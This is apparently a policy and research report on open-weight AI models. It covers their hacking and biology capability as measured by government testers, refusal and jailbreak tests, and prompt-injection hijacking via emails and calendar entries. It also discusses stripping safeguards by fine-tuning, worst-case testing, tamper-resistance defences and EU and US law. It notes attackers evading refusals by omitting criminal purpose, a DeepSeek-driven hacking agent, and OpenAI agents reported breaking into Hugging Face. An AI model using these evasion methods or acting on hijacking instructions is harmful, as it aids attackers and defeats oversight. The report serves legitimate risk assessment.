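The last row counts from Mythos 5's release to the day Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro. Counting to the day the weights came out would add 12 days.

Some researchers think the official tests underestimate open-weight models. AISI partly agrees, writing in July that its set-up probably underestimated their maximum capability slightly because it had made no special effort to find the prompts, tools or settings that suited them.

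The token limit could also have lowered K3's results, since some of its attempts at The Last Ones may have ended because they ran out of tokens. An Opus run of 100 million tokens cost AISI $85. That is far less per token than Anthropic charges for new text, so most of those tokens were probably the agent rereading its earlier work. A model that writes a lot has more to reread and would reach the limit sooner. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, K3 used about twice as many tokens in a plain harness as in a richer one.

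For GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, there is good evidence against this explanation on the skill tasks. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 of its tasks instead of 70, both models still matched the same closed models. A larger budget helps closed models too, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the lag.

Noah Lebovic, who writes about AI and hacking, tests open-weight models on ten scenarios where they must find and exploit a vulnerability by themselves. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) found that V4 Pro was weaker on its own than GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2. But V4 Pro approached the scenarios differently, so using the two together increased what open-weight models could do.

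This objection is stronger than the complaint about token limits because an attacker can try several models on one target and needs only one to succeed. If two models each solve half of all scenarios and their failures are unrelated, at least one will succeed on 75%. AISI and CAISI score each model separately, so their results omit this gain. Ten scenarios are too few to measure the gain well, and attackers with access to several closed models could combine those too. Lebovic's result therefore suggests that open-weight models are more dangerous than their individual scores imply, but does not show that they are closer to the frontier.

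In a post published four days earlier, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputed a White House memorandum about distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. According to the memorandum, distilled models only appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. Lebovic replied that this had been true a few months before but was no longer always true, and gave GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

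Two security companies also found GLM-5.2 stronger than the official tests did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) points out that those tests don't show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at creating exploits. Finding a vulnerability is only the start of an attack, so GLM-5.2 could match the best models at finding them and still score 21.4% on ExploitBench.

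Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3 is longer than CAISI's, which suggests that government tests aren't seriously unfair to open-weight models. If they were, independent groups would probably report a shorter lag. This isn't decisive, because Epoch AI may use equally plain set-ups, but a lag of roughly four to seven months fits most of the results. The official tests are more likely to be wrong about how much an open-weight model can do at its best than about the lag, because a determined attacker would put more effort into prompts, tools and combinations of models than AISI did.

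### Which requests do the models refuse?

AISI and CAISI turn off the filters around closed models when they measure hacking ability, because they want to know the most that the models can do. Public users get the filters, so a criminal without special access may get more help from an open-weight model than from a closed model that is better at hacking.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to answer 30 questions about offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and picked the one that worked best. Even with that one, GLM-5.2 refused most of the questions, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

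When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. Each task allowed up to 300 turns of work on an exploit, with no openly malicious purpose. Security researchers do such work legitimately, so a model that refused all of it would be much less useful to defenders. But the result also means an attacker can avoid GLM-5.2's refusals by leaving out the criminal purpose.

Safeguards on other open-weight models also did little to block cyberattack tasks. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's skill tasks, usually in reverse engineering, but complied after AISI asked again a few times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. K3.1 Pro refused nothing on AISI's ranges, and GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's tests. All these tests used models with their original safeguards, which anyone who has the weights can remove.

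CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in an email, document or calendar entry that it would read while working for someone else. None of the 31 public attacks worked. Against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US ones. This is good news for people who use GLM-5.2 as an agent, but it has little bearing on misuse by the person in control of the model.

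Z.ai had published extensive results on how well GLM-5.2 codes, but none on its hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

### What is known about biology?

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but many more than the US models, and in more detail. Public jailbreaks did not change this ranking.

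Part of the difference comes from how developers deploy their models. CAISI tested the US models with the filters that public users face, including biology filters where the developer had them. It ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, so only the model's own training could produce a refusal. This comparison is right for judging risk, because anyone who downloads the weights faces no filter either. But the results don't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully than the US companies did.

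A more important limitation is that CAISI scored whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. A detailed wrong answer could waste a would-be attacker's time. But the general science tests suggest that lack of knowledge is not much of a barrier to correct answers. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 74.5% on FrontierScience, compared with 90.9% and 79.5% for Opus 4.8. Both benchmarks also cover physics and chemistry, so they are only a rough guide to what the model knows about biology.

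Neither kind of test shows whether GLM-5.2 would help anyone cause harm. Biological work takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as information. To measure the model's contribution, researchers would have to give safe tasks that need similar skills to people who use the model and to comparable people who have only ordinary sources. CAISI's result is a reason to run such a study on open-weight models, but by itself it is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

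### Attacks on real targets

The most detailed public case comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, describes Unit 42's account of a Chinese-speaking person who connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent harness and gave it orders through a messaging app. The targets were in three countries, including China and Malaysia.

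The agent worked with considerable independence. When an initial attempt failed, it searched for other serious vulnerabilities, looked for published exploits and decided which ones to try. But the three autonomous attacks that Poireault lists all failed, because the targets required a login or had disabled the feature the agent needed. The attacks that had some success were manual, and in one of them the attacker stole data. Unit 42 found that the campaign had limited impact and did not fully compromise any intended target.

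Unit 42's Andy Piazza still concluded that AI had let the attacker work much faster and on a larger scale, and he considers the trend more important than the outcome. His view is reasonable, since the agent took over the tedious work of searching and sorting. But the case is weak evidence about open weights in particular, because Poireault doesn't report whether the attacker ran the model privately or paid for DeepSeek's own service. If the attacker used the service, DeepSeek could have blocked the account, just as OpenAI or Anthropic could.

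State-backed groups seem to be using these models too. In Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malicious software. The researchers could not always identify the model, but they say DeepSeek's models are popular because they perform well and hackers can customise them. AI may not account for the whole increase, since the groups may also have grown or received new orders in the same period.

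These skilled hackers used AI to do more of what they could already do. Tests of autonomous attacks don't measure that benefit. A model that stalls at step 11 of The Last Ones could still save an experienced team many hours a week. The ranges may therefore overstate what an agent could do alone against a defended company and leave much of its value to a professional attacker unmeasured.

Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help contain the attack, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

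## Can tests of the released model show what a modified copy could do?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a better harness, train it further or remove its refusals. A test of the original model doesn't measure the effects of these changes. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI called its safeguard results a lower bound because it had tested the model only with its trained refusals in place.

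### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound on a model's ability is a level that someone has shown it can reach. An upper bound is a level that nobody could push it past. If *S*(*m*) is the score of a modified copy *m*, the figure that matters most before a release is

*U*(*B*, *t*) = the highest *S*(*m*) among all copies that an attacker with budget *B* could make by date *t*

The released model's true score can't exceed *U*, since an attacker can always leave the model unchanged, but the score may be far lower than *U*. Testing a modified copy can raise the lower bound on *U*, but no number of such tests can prove that a better copy is impossible.

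Tests of a released model can greatly underestimate what a modified copy could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an example involving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and to do well in biology, the copy scored higher than the experts. Although the 0% was accurate for the released model, it was useless as an estimate of that model's knowledge.

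The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove refusals, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone, including unskilled users. The framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, also cites evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between intact and stripped models grows with model size. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals too.

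### How much can a model gain after release?

Kimi K3 is the clearest recent example. Moonshot launched it in July 2026 and began selling K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, 99 days later. Franzen lists independent scores for both, mainly from Artificial Analysis. The last column shows K3.1 Pro's odds of success divided by K3's.

| Test | Subject | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
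| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 13% | 67% | 14 times |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Software security | 58% | 95% | 14 times |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business software | 58% | 73% | 2 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 47% | 52% | 1.2 times |
| CritPt | Research physics | 23% | 25% | 1.1 times |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% | 1.1 times |

The largest gains came on tasks that take a long series of actions, while scores on difficult questions barely changed. K3 probably had much of the necessary knowledge in July and later learned to use it more reliably. Hacking also depends on long series of actions, so a safety test of the released model would miss this kind of gain. K3 rarely completed The Last Ones, while K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on harder ranges.

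Training may not explain the whole rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, changing only the harness raised K3's score from 11% to 29%, though that is still less than half of the 67% score.

Outside companies also report large gains. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes an automated process that adapts an open-weight model's training data, harness and weights to one kind of work. Noeri says this process raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on PRBench, a test of finance and law, from 48.7% to 66.0%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% at its best setting. These are the company's own claims, and it wants customers for the process.

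Noeri's figures also show that part of the gain came with much higher spending per task. The version that scored 66.0% cost 13.1 cents per task, about seven times as much as the original model. A cheaper version scored 57.4% at 2.1 cents, close to the original's 1.8, so about half of the 17-point gain came at almost no extra running cost. Because Noeri changed the harness and the model together, the scores don't show how much the weights improved.

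The results closest to biology were less impressive. Noeri's best versions scored 75.7% on DrugDiscoveryBench and 80.0% on LabBench2, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 75.8% and 81.4%. Specialising an open-weight model can evidently make it about as good as a strong closed model at biology research, but these tests measure legitimate work and provide little evidence of how much the model could help with weapons.

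### What could an outsider with modest resources achieve?

Moonshot had K3's training data, the staff who built it and a large supply of computing power. Few outsiders have anything comparable. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups:

- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks
- skilled developers with a single server and free fine-tuning tools
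- professional teams that can retrain a whole model and build agent software
- organisations with money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's

K3.1 Pro shows what the last group can do. For everyone else, hardware is a serious obstacle to working with the largest models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the requirements for Inkling, an American open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. Running it at 16-bit precision takes 2 terabytes of GPU memory, which means eight B300s or sixteen H200s. Retraining all the weights takes several times more memory, because the training software has to store extra numbers for every weight. Methods that train only a small add-on need much less.

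A smaller team could rent the hardware or use a hosted fine-tuning service, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, though the host could cut off a criminal customer.

Smaller models are cheap to train, but they start out less capable. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved greatly with *SWE-smith* training but still scored only 40% on SWE-bench Verified, far below an unmodified GLM-5.2. An attacker with little money would usually gain more by downloading a better model than by improving a weak one.

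A small team can probably get a model without refusals, build a good harness and specialise a mid-sized model in one field. A broad gain like K3.1 Pro's looks out of reach for such a team for now, but the team can download K3.1 Pro itself because Moonshot published the weights.

### How did OpenAI attack its own model?

In worst-case testing, a developer imitates an attacker before releasing its model. It trains private copies of the model to be as harmful as possible and measures what they can do. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b, which the company released in August 2025.

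The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which most attackers with that budget probably don't have. They trained one copy only to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. They trained other copies specifically for biology or hacking.

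The biology copy learned to search the web more effectively and was trained on specialist material. It was compared with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A biology model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The copy beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

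To test hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues trained a copy on 264 competition puzzles and tested it on professional-level puzzles kept out of training. Its scores rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The copy could browse the web but didn't try to in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Other ways of drawing out ability added at most 4 percentage points.

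The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably set off alarms long before the 367th.

The biology results are good evidence that an attacker with a similar budget couldn't easily have pushed gpt-oss far past o3 in 2025. The hacking results are weaker evidence. The copy often failed because it mismanaged its time, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues reasonably concluded that more hacking practice wouldn't fix such general faults. But K3's improvement suggests that a larger and broader training run might have fixed them.

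The study also underestimated what attackers could do with other open-weight models, because OpenAI did not give them the same harmful training as gpt-oss. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, but overstating the danger is the safer error in a study of added risk.

### What did the outside reviewers check?

Repeating the fine-tuning would have taken a lot of computing power, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented. The ninth may be METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model "High", which METR considered only partly addressed.

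METR put particular weight on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on it. The test's accuracy was therefore important, and METR asked for extra checks. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance and reran every model on a corrected one. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the test more closely.

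The review was tightly limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says its conclusions stayed the same. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

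OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" biological ability in advance, but it didn't share the numbers or its reasons for them. Readers can therefore check that the modified copies mostly scored below o3 on the company's biology tests, but not how close o3 was to those thresholds.

### Have developers repeated the test in 2026?

Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight releases. They describe early access for vetted security partners and safety evaluations before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, but they mention no fine-tuning test.

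Thinking Machines ran the closest counterpart to OpenAI's study. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained copies of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The copies gave no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tested it on weapons and hacking.

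The fine-tuning that Thinking Machines describes removed refusals but did not teach the copies more biology or hacking, so it reproduces only the easier half of OpenAI's experiment. The company calls it an attempt to draw out worst-case ability, which is too strong, and its post gives no scores. The test is still useful because it measures what the model can already do once the refusals are gone.

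*Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for a small Meta model, rates chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" and gives cyber risk the same rating, marked "inferred". Neither rating measures how a copy modified for harmful use would score. This matters more for large models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a release with 816 billion parameters on October 15. To match OpenAI's study, a developer of such a model would have to train a copy for harmful capabilities and publish its scores beside the original's.

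OpenAI and Thinking Machines both based their conclusions partly on comparisons with other open-weight models. This is sensible for a single release, since a model adds little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable one. But if every developer releases a model slightly stronger than the last, the total danger can become large without any release seeming to add much. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

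### Leaving dangerous material out of training

One defence is to remove dangerous documents before training. An attacker cannot recover a fact from a model that never learned it. Thinking Machines suggests this could work for biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents.

Tse and colleagues summarise encouraging recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched after training. Filtering did not lower the filtered models' performance on unrelated tasks.

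Reducing the amount of biology data seems much less effective than removing the hazardous material. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well in biology. A likely reason is that many facts appear in more than one document, so a model can still learn them from the remaining half. But one comparison can't rule out the effect of other differences in their training.

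Filtering training data doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information later. An agent with a search tool can look up what its developer removed, and a capable model may be able to work some of it out. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter, because what someone needs to know to exploit a flaw overlaps heavily with what they need to know to repair it. Researchers also don't yet know which documents produce which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

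### Training a model to resist tampering

Another defence is to train the finished model so that later harmful training fails. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines this failure in terms of two losses. Harmful loss, *L*ₕ, measures how poorly the model predicts harmful answers, and capability loss, *L*꜀, measures how poorly it does ordinary tasks. The attacker needs both to be low, because they want a model that complies with harmful requests and remains generally capable. The defence works if either loss is high after the attacker's training, whether because the model hasn't learned the harmful answers or because the training has damaged its general abilities.

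The attacker chooses the training data, the method and the number of steps. A defence that holds for 100 steps may fail at 1,000, and *A Few Steps Further* finds that such defences erode as training continues, so published results are hard to interpret if readers don't know how long the attack ran.

Some attacks need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current defences improve a model's basic safety but leave the harmful knowledge from its original training in place. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples has broken leading methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

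*Gradient Immunity* (2026) instead protects a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for instance by freezing or encrypting it, so that an attacker can train only the rest. The study excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but an attacker with a complete, readable copy of the weights can still try. Encryption could prevent this only if the weights stayed locked while the model ran, which nobody has demonstrated for a model near the frontier.

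Researchers also lack a common way to compare defences. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis" in the field, because each paper chooses its own attacks, type of attacker and measure of success. Its public toolkit runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, which makes it harder for a developer to announce a defence after testing it only against a weak attack. A defence that survived all nine could still fail against an attack the toolkit doesn't include.

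For now, removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is a more promising defence for biology than tamper resistance, and neither offers much protection against hacking. Tamper resistance may delay an unskilled attacker, but a developer shouldn't count on it when deciding whether to publish the weights.

### What would support an upper bound?

Strictly, each simulated attack gives only a better lower bound on harm, although Tse and colleagues write that simulated attacks give "tighter upper bounds". The result is a reasonable estimate of the upper bound if the testers had at least as much money, data, skill and time as the attackers they have in mind, and a harness at least as good.

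The results are more convincing if the testers show how scores changed with more effort. Suppose a copy scores 30% after $250,000 of training, 38% after $500,000 and 39% after $1 million. The last doubling added only one point, so another is unlikely to add much with the same method. A different method could still do better. For example, OpenAI found that having many copies of its biology model vote on answers didn't improve scores, but that is little evidence of what new training data might achieve.

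The reason the model failed a test also affects whether a modified copy would fail it. If transcripts show that the model lacked a fact, the limit may hold until someone supplies it, but if the model gave up early or mishandled a tool, a better harness or more training might quickly remove the limit. Separate teams using different methods would also provide stronger evidence of a limit than one team, since they are less likely to overlook the same improvement.

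Even a strong upper bound weakens with time, because training gets cheaper, harnesses improve, and newer models produce better examples for older ones to learn from. If the price of a given improvement halved every year, a test that covered attackers with budgets of up to $1 million in 2026 would cover only those with up to $250,000 in 2028. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any important change to a model's training data, architecture or tools, but outsiders make such changes without telling the developer.

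An upper bound that assumes a small budget also stops holding once a well-resourced group publishes an improved copy. OpenAI's threat model left this case out. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases its own weights. Moonshot itself published an improved version of K3 when it released K3.1 Pro's weights 111 days after K3's launch. From that day, any upper bound on K3 that had assumed a small budget was out of date, because anyone could download the result of the expensive training for free.

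## What does the law require of a developer that releases weights?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). No law in the European Union, the United States or China required an outsider to check Moonshot's scores before the release. The EU's rules come closest. They require the developer of a very capable model to test it for serious risks, and a regulator may run its own tests. American state laws apply mainly to companies with large revenues, and China's newest rules are about exports.

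### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering weights for download counts, so a Chinese or American developer that posts a model on Hugging Face for Europeans to use has to comply. Article 53 of the Act gives the developer four duties:

- write technical documentation, including test results, and supply it to the European Commission's AI Office on request
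- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, which is more than most open-weight developers have traditionally published. In the Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. A summary could show that a developer had trained on GitHub, but not whether it had removed the SWE-bench fixes from the training data.

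The exemption does not apply if the model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as parameter count, benchmark results and number of users.

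The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must also evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft means little once anyone can download the weights. The developer may run all the evaluations itself, although a voluntary code of practice asks its signatories to bring in outside evaluators in many cases.

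The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Supplying incorrect or misleading information is an offence, so a false benchmark score in the technical documentation could lead to a fine, but the Commission has no duty to check for false scores.

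The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop Moonshot from selling access in Europe and require it to take down its own download page, but existing copies would remain.

The rules largely don't cover modified copies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so anyone who publishes a copy of a large model with its refusals removed has no duty under these provisions to test it, though they may break other laws.

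### Does Kimi K3's licence qualify for the exemption?

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model. Kimi K3 easily meets the publication requirement, but its licence is a problem.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compares Kimi K3's licence with the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2 in 2025. K2 had the permissive MIT licence with one added condition: any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". EU law allows open-source licences to require credit, so K2's terms probably would have qualified as open source.

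K3's licence keeps a similar display rule and adds a stricter one for "Model as a Service" businesses, meaning companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold applies to total revenue, so a large cloud company would need an agreement even if it earned very little from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and argues that it covers almost every cloud platform that resells models.

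Most other businesses can use K3 without paying. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that internal use is unrestricted and that customer-facing chatbots and features built into other products don't count as Model as a Service. An outside evaluator that runs K3 on its own servers shouldn't normally need Moonshot's permission.

An open-source licence has to be open to everyone, including competitors. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if specific uses require a separate commercial licence. The Act's preamble also excludes models that developers provide for a price. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of its agreements with hosts, which is a price.

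K3's licence therefore almost certainly fails the test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but it is hard to see how a court could read K3's terms as free for everyone. Moonshot hasn't claimed that the licence passes, and Willison points out that the company consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

The answer has little practical effect for K3, because a model that capable would probably be classed as having systemic risk and lose the exemption anyway. It matters more for smaller models. A developer that releases one under K3's terms takes on documentation duties that it would have avoided with the plain MIT licence, which DeepSeek and Z.ai have generally used.

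### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any company that controls them or that they control.

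A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It could lawfully report that none were. A smaller developer of a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

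Developers of both sizes must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Neither may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. This ban doesn't cover ordinary benchmark scores, since a developer that exaggerates a model's coding ability isn't making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 doesn't exempt open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers releasing weights.

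New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

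The audits required by Illinois's SB 315 are the only mandatory outside check in any of these laws. But the law is about safety, and an auditor could establish whether a company follows its safety framework without rerunning any coding benchmarks. An annual audit also doesn't have to come before a release, so the weights could be public for months before an audit.

### Which open-weight developers do the state laws cover?

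Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have released open weights and have revenues far above the $500 million threshold. Z.ai and MiniMax reported 2025 revenues of roughly $100 million or less in their Hong Kong accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek are private, but press estimates put Moonshot's 2025 revenue well below the threshold. Alibaba has a stake in Moonshot, but Alibaba's revenue would count only if it controlled Moonshot. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines are young and unlikely to qualify. In 2026, the large-developer duties therefore do not apply to the companies that develop most of the leading open-weight models.

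This could change quickly, because the test for 2027 uses revenue from 2026. If sales of K3 and K3.1 Pro raised Moonshot's 2026 revenue above $500 million, the company would meet the revenue test in all three states.

It would still need a model above the computing threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose a model of K3's size activated the same share of its parameters as Reflection's Beam, about 4.6%, and trained on 30 trillion tokens. It would need about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of the American one. To reach 10²⁶ with that much data, it would have to activate about 560 billion parameters for every token, a fifth of its total. The true figures for K3 may be different, but a model can clearly be among the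 best in the world and still be too small for the state laws.

The computing threshold also limits what the laws require of big companies. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of its closed models. But its gpt-oss-120b was probably trained with far too little computing power to count as a frontier model, so releasing a similar model today wouldn't require a risk report.

Foreign developers aren't exempt from these laws. SB 53 doesn't mention nationality, and New York's law covers models deployed in the state, wherever they were trained. To enforce either law against a company such as Moonshot, a state would have to show that its courts have authority over the company, and it might then struggle to collect a fine if the company had no American assets.

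Companies that only host someone else's model aren't developers under SB 53, because they didn't train it. An American cloud service can therefore sell access to a Chinese model without publishing a risk assessment, even if the model's developer has never published one. This is a significant gap, because the host is often the only company involved that a state could easily enforce its law against.

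### Washington's debate over Chinese models

No federal law requires a developer to test an open-weight model before releasing it. The 2026 debate in Washington was mostly about whether Americans should use Chinese models.

One option was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

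Kimi K3's launch in July revived the argument. According to Stan's *White House* (2026), a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reports that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful American ones because the Chinese models cost less.

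Officials then considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. It also states that an Entity List designation would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology, but this is doubtful for open weights, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. A designation would do more to stop American firms from supplying Moonshot with chips or signing agreements that involve sending it technology.

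In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) confirmed in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response: purchasing bans, support for American open-weight models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI.

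None of these measures would verify a developer's claims. Under a disclosure rule, customers would learn that a company uses a Chinese model, but not whether the model is as good or as safe as its developer says. Without an audit of Moonshot, the public has only an official's accusation and an executive's disagreement. An auditor with access to Moonshot's purchase records and training logs could probably establish which chips it used and whether it trained on another company's outputs.

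### China's rules on releasing weights

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These rules cover Moonshot's Kimi app, but they weren't written to control the release of weights abroad.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (August 2026) argued that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for more open source but also for AI to remain secure and controllable.

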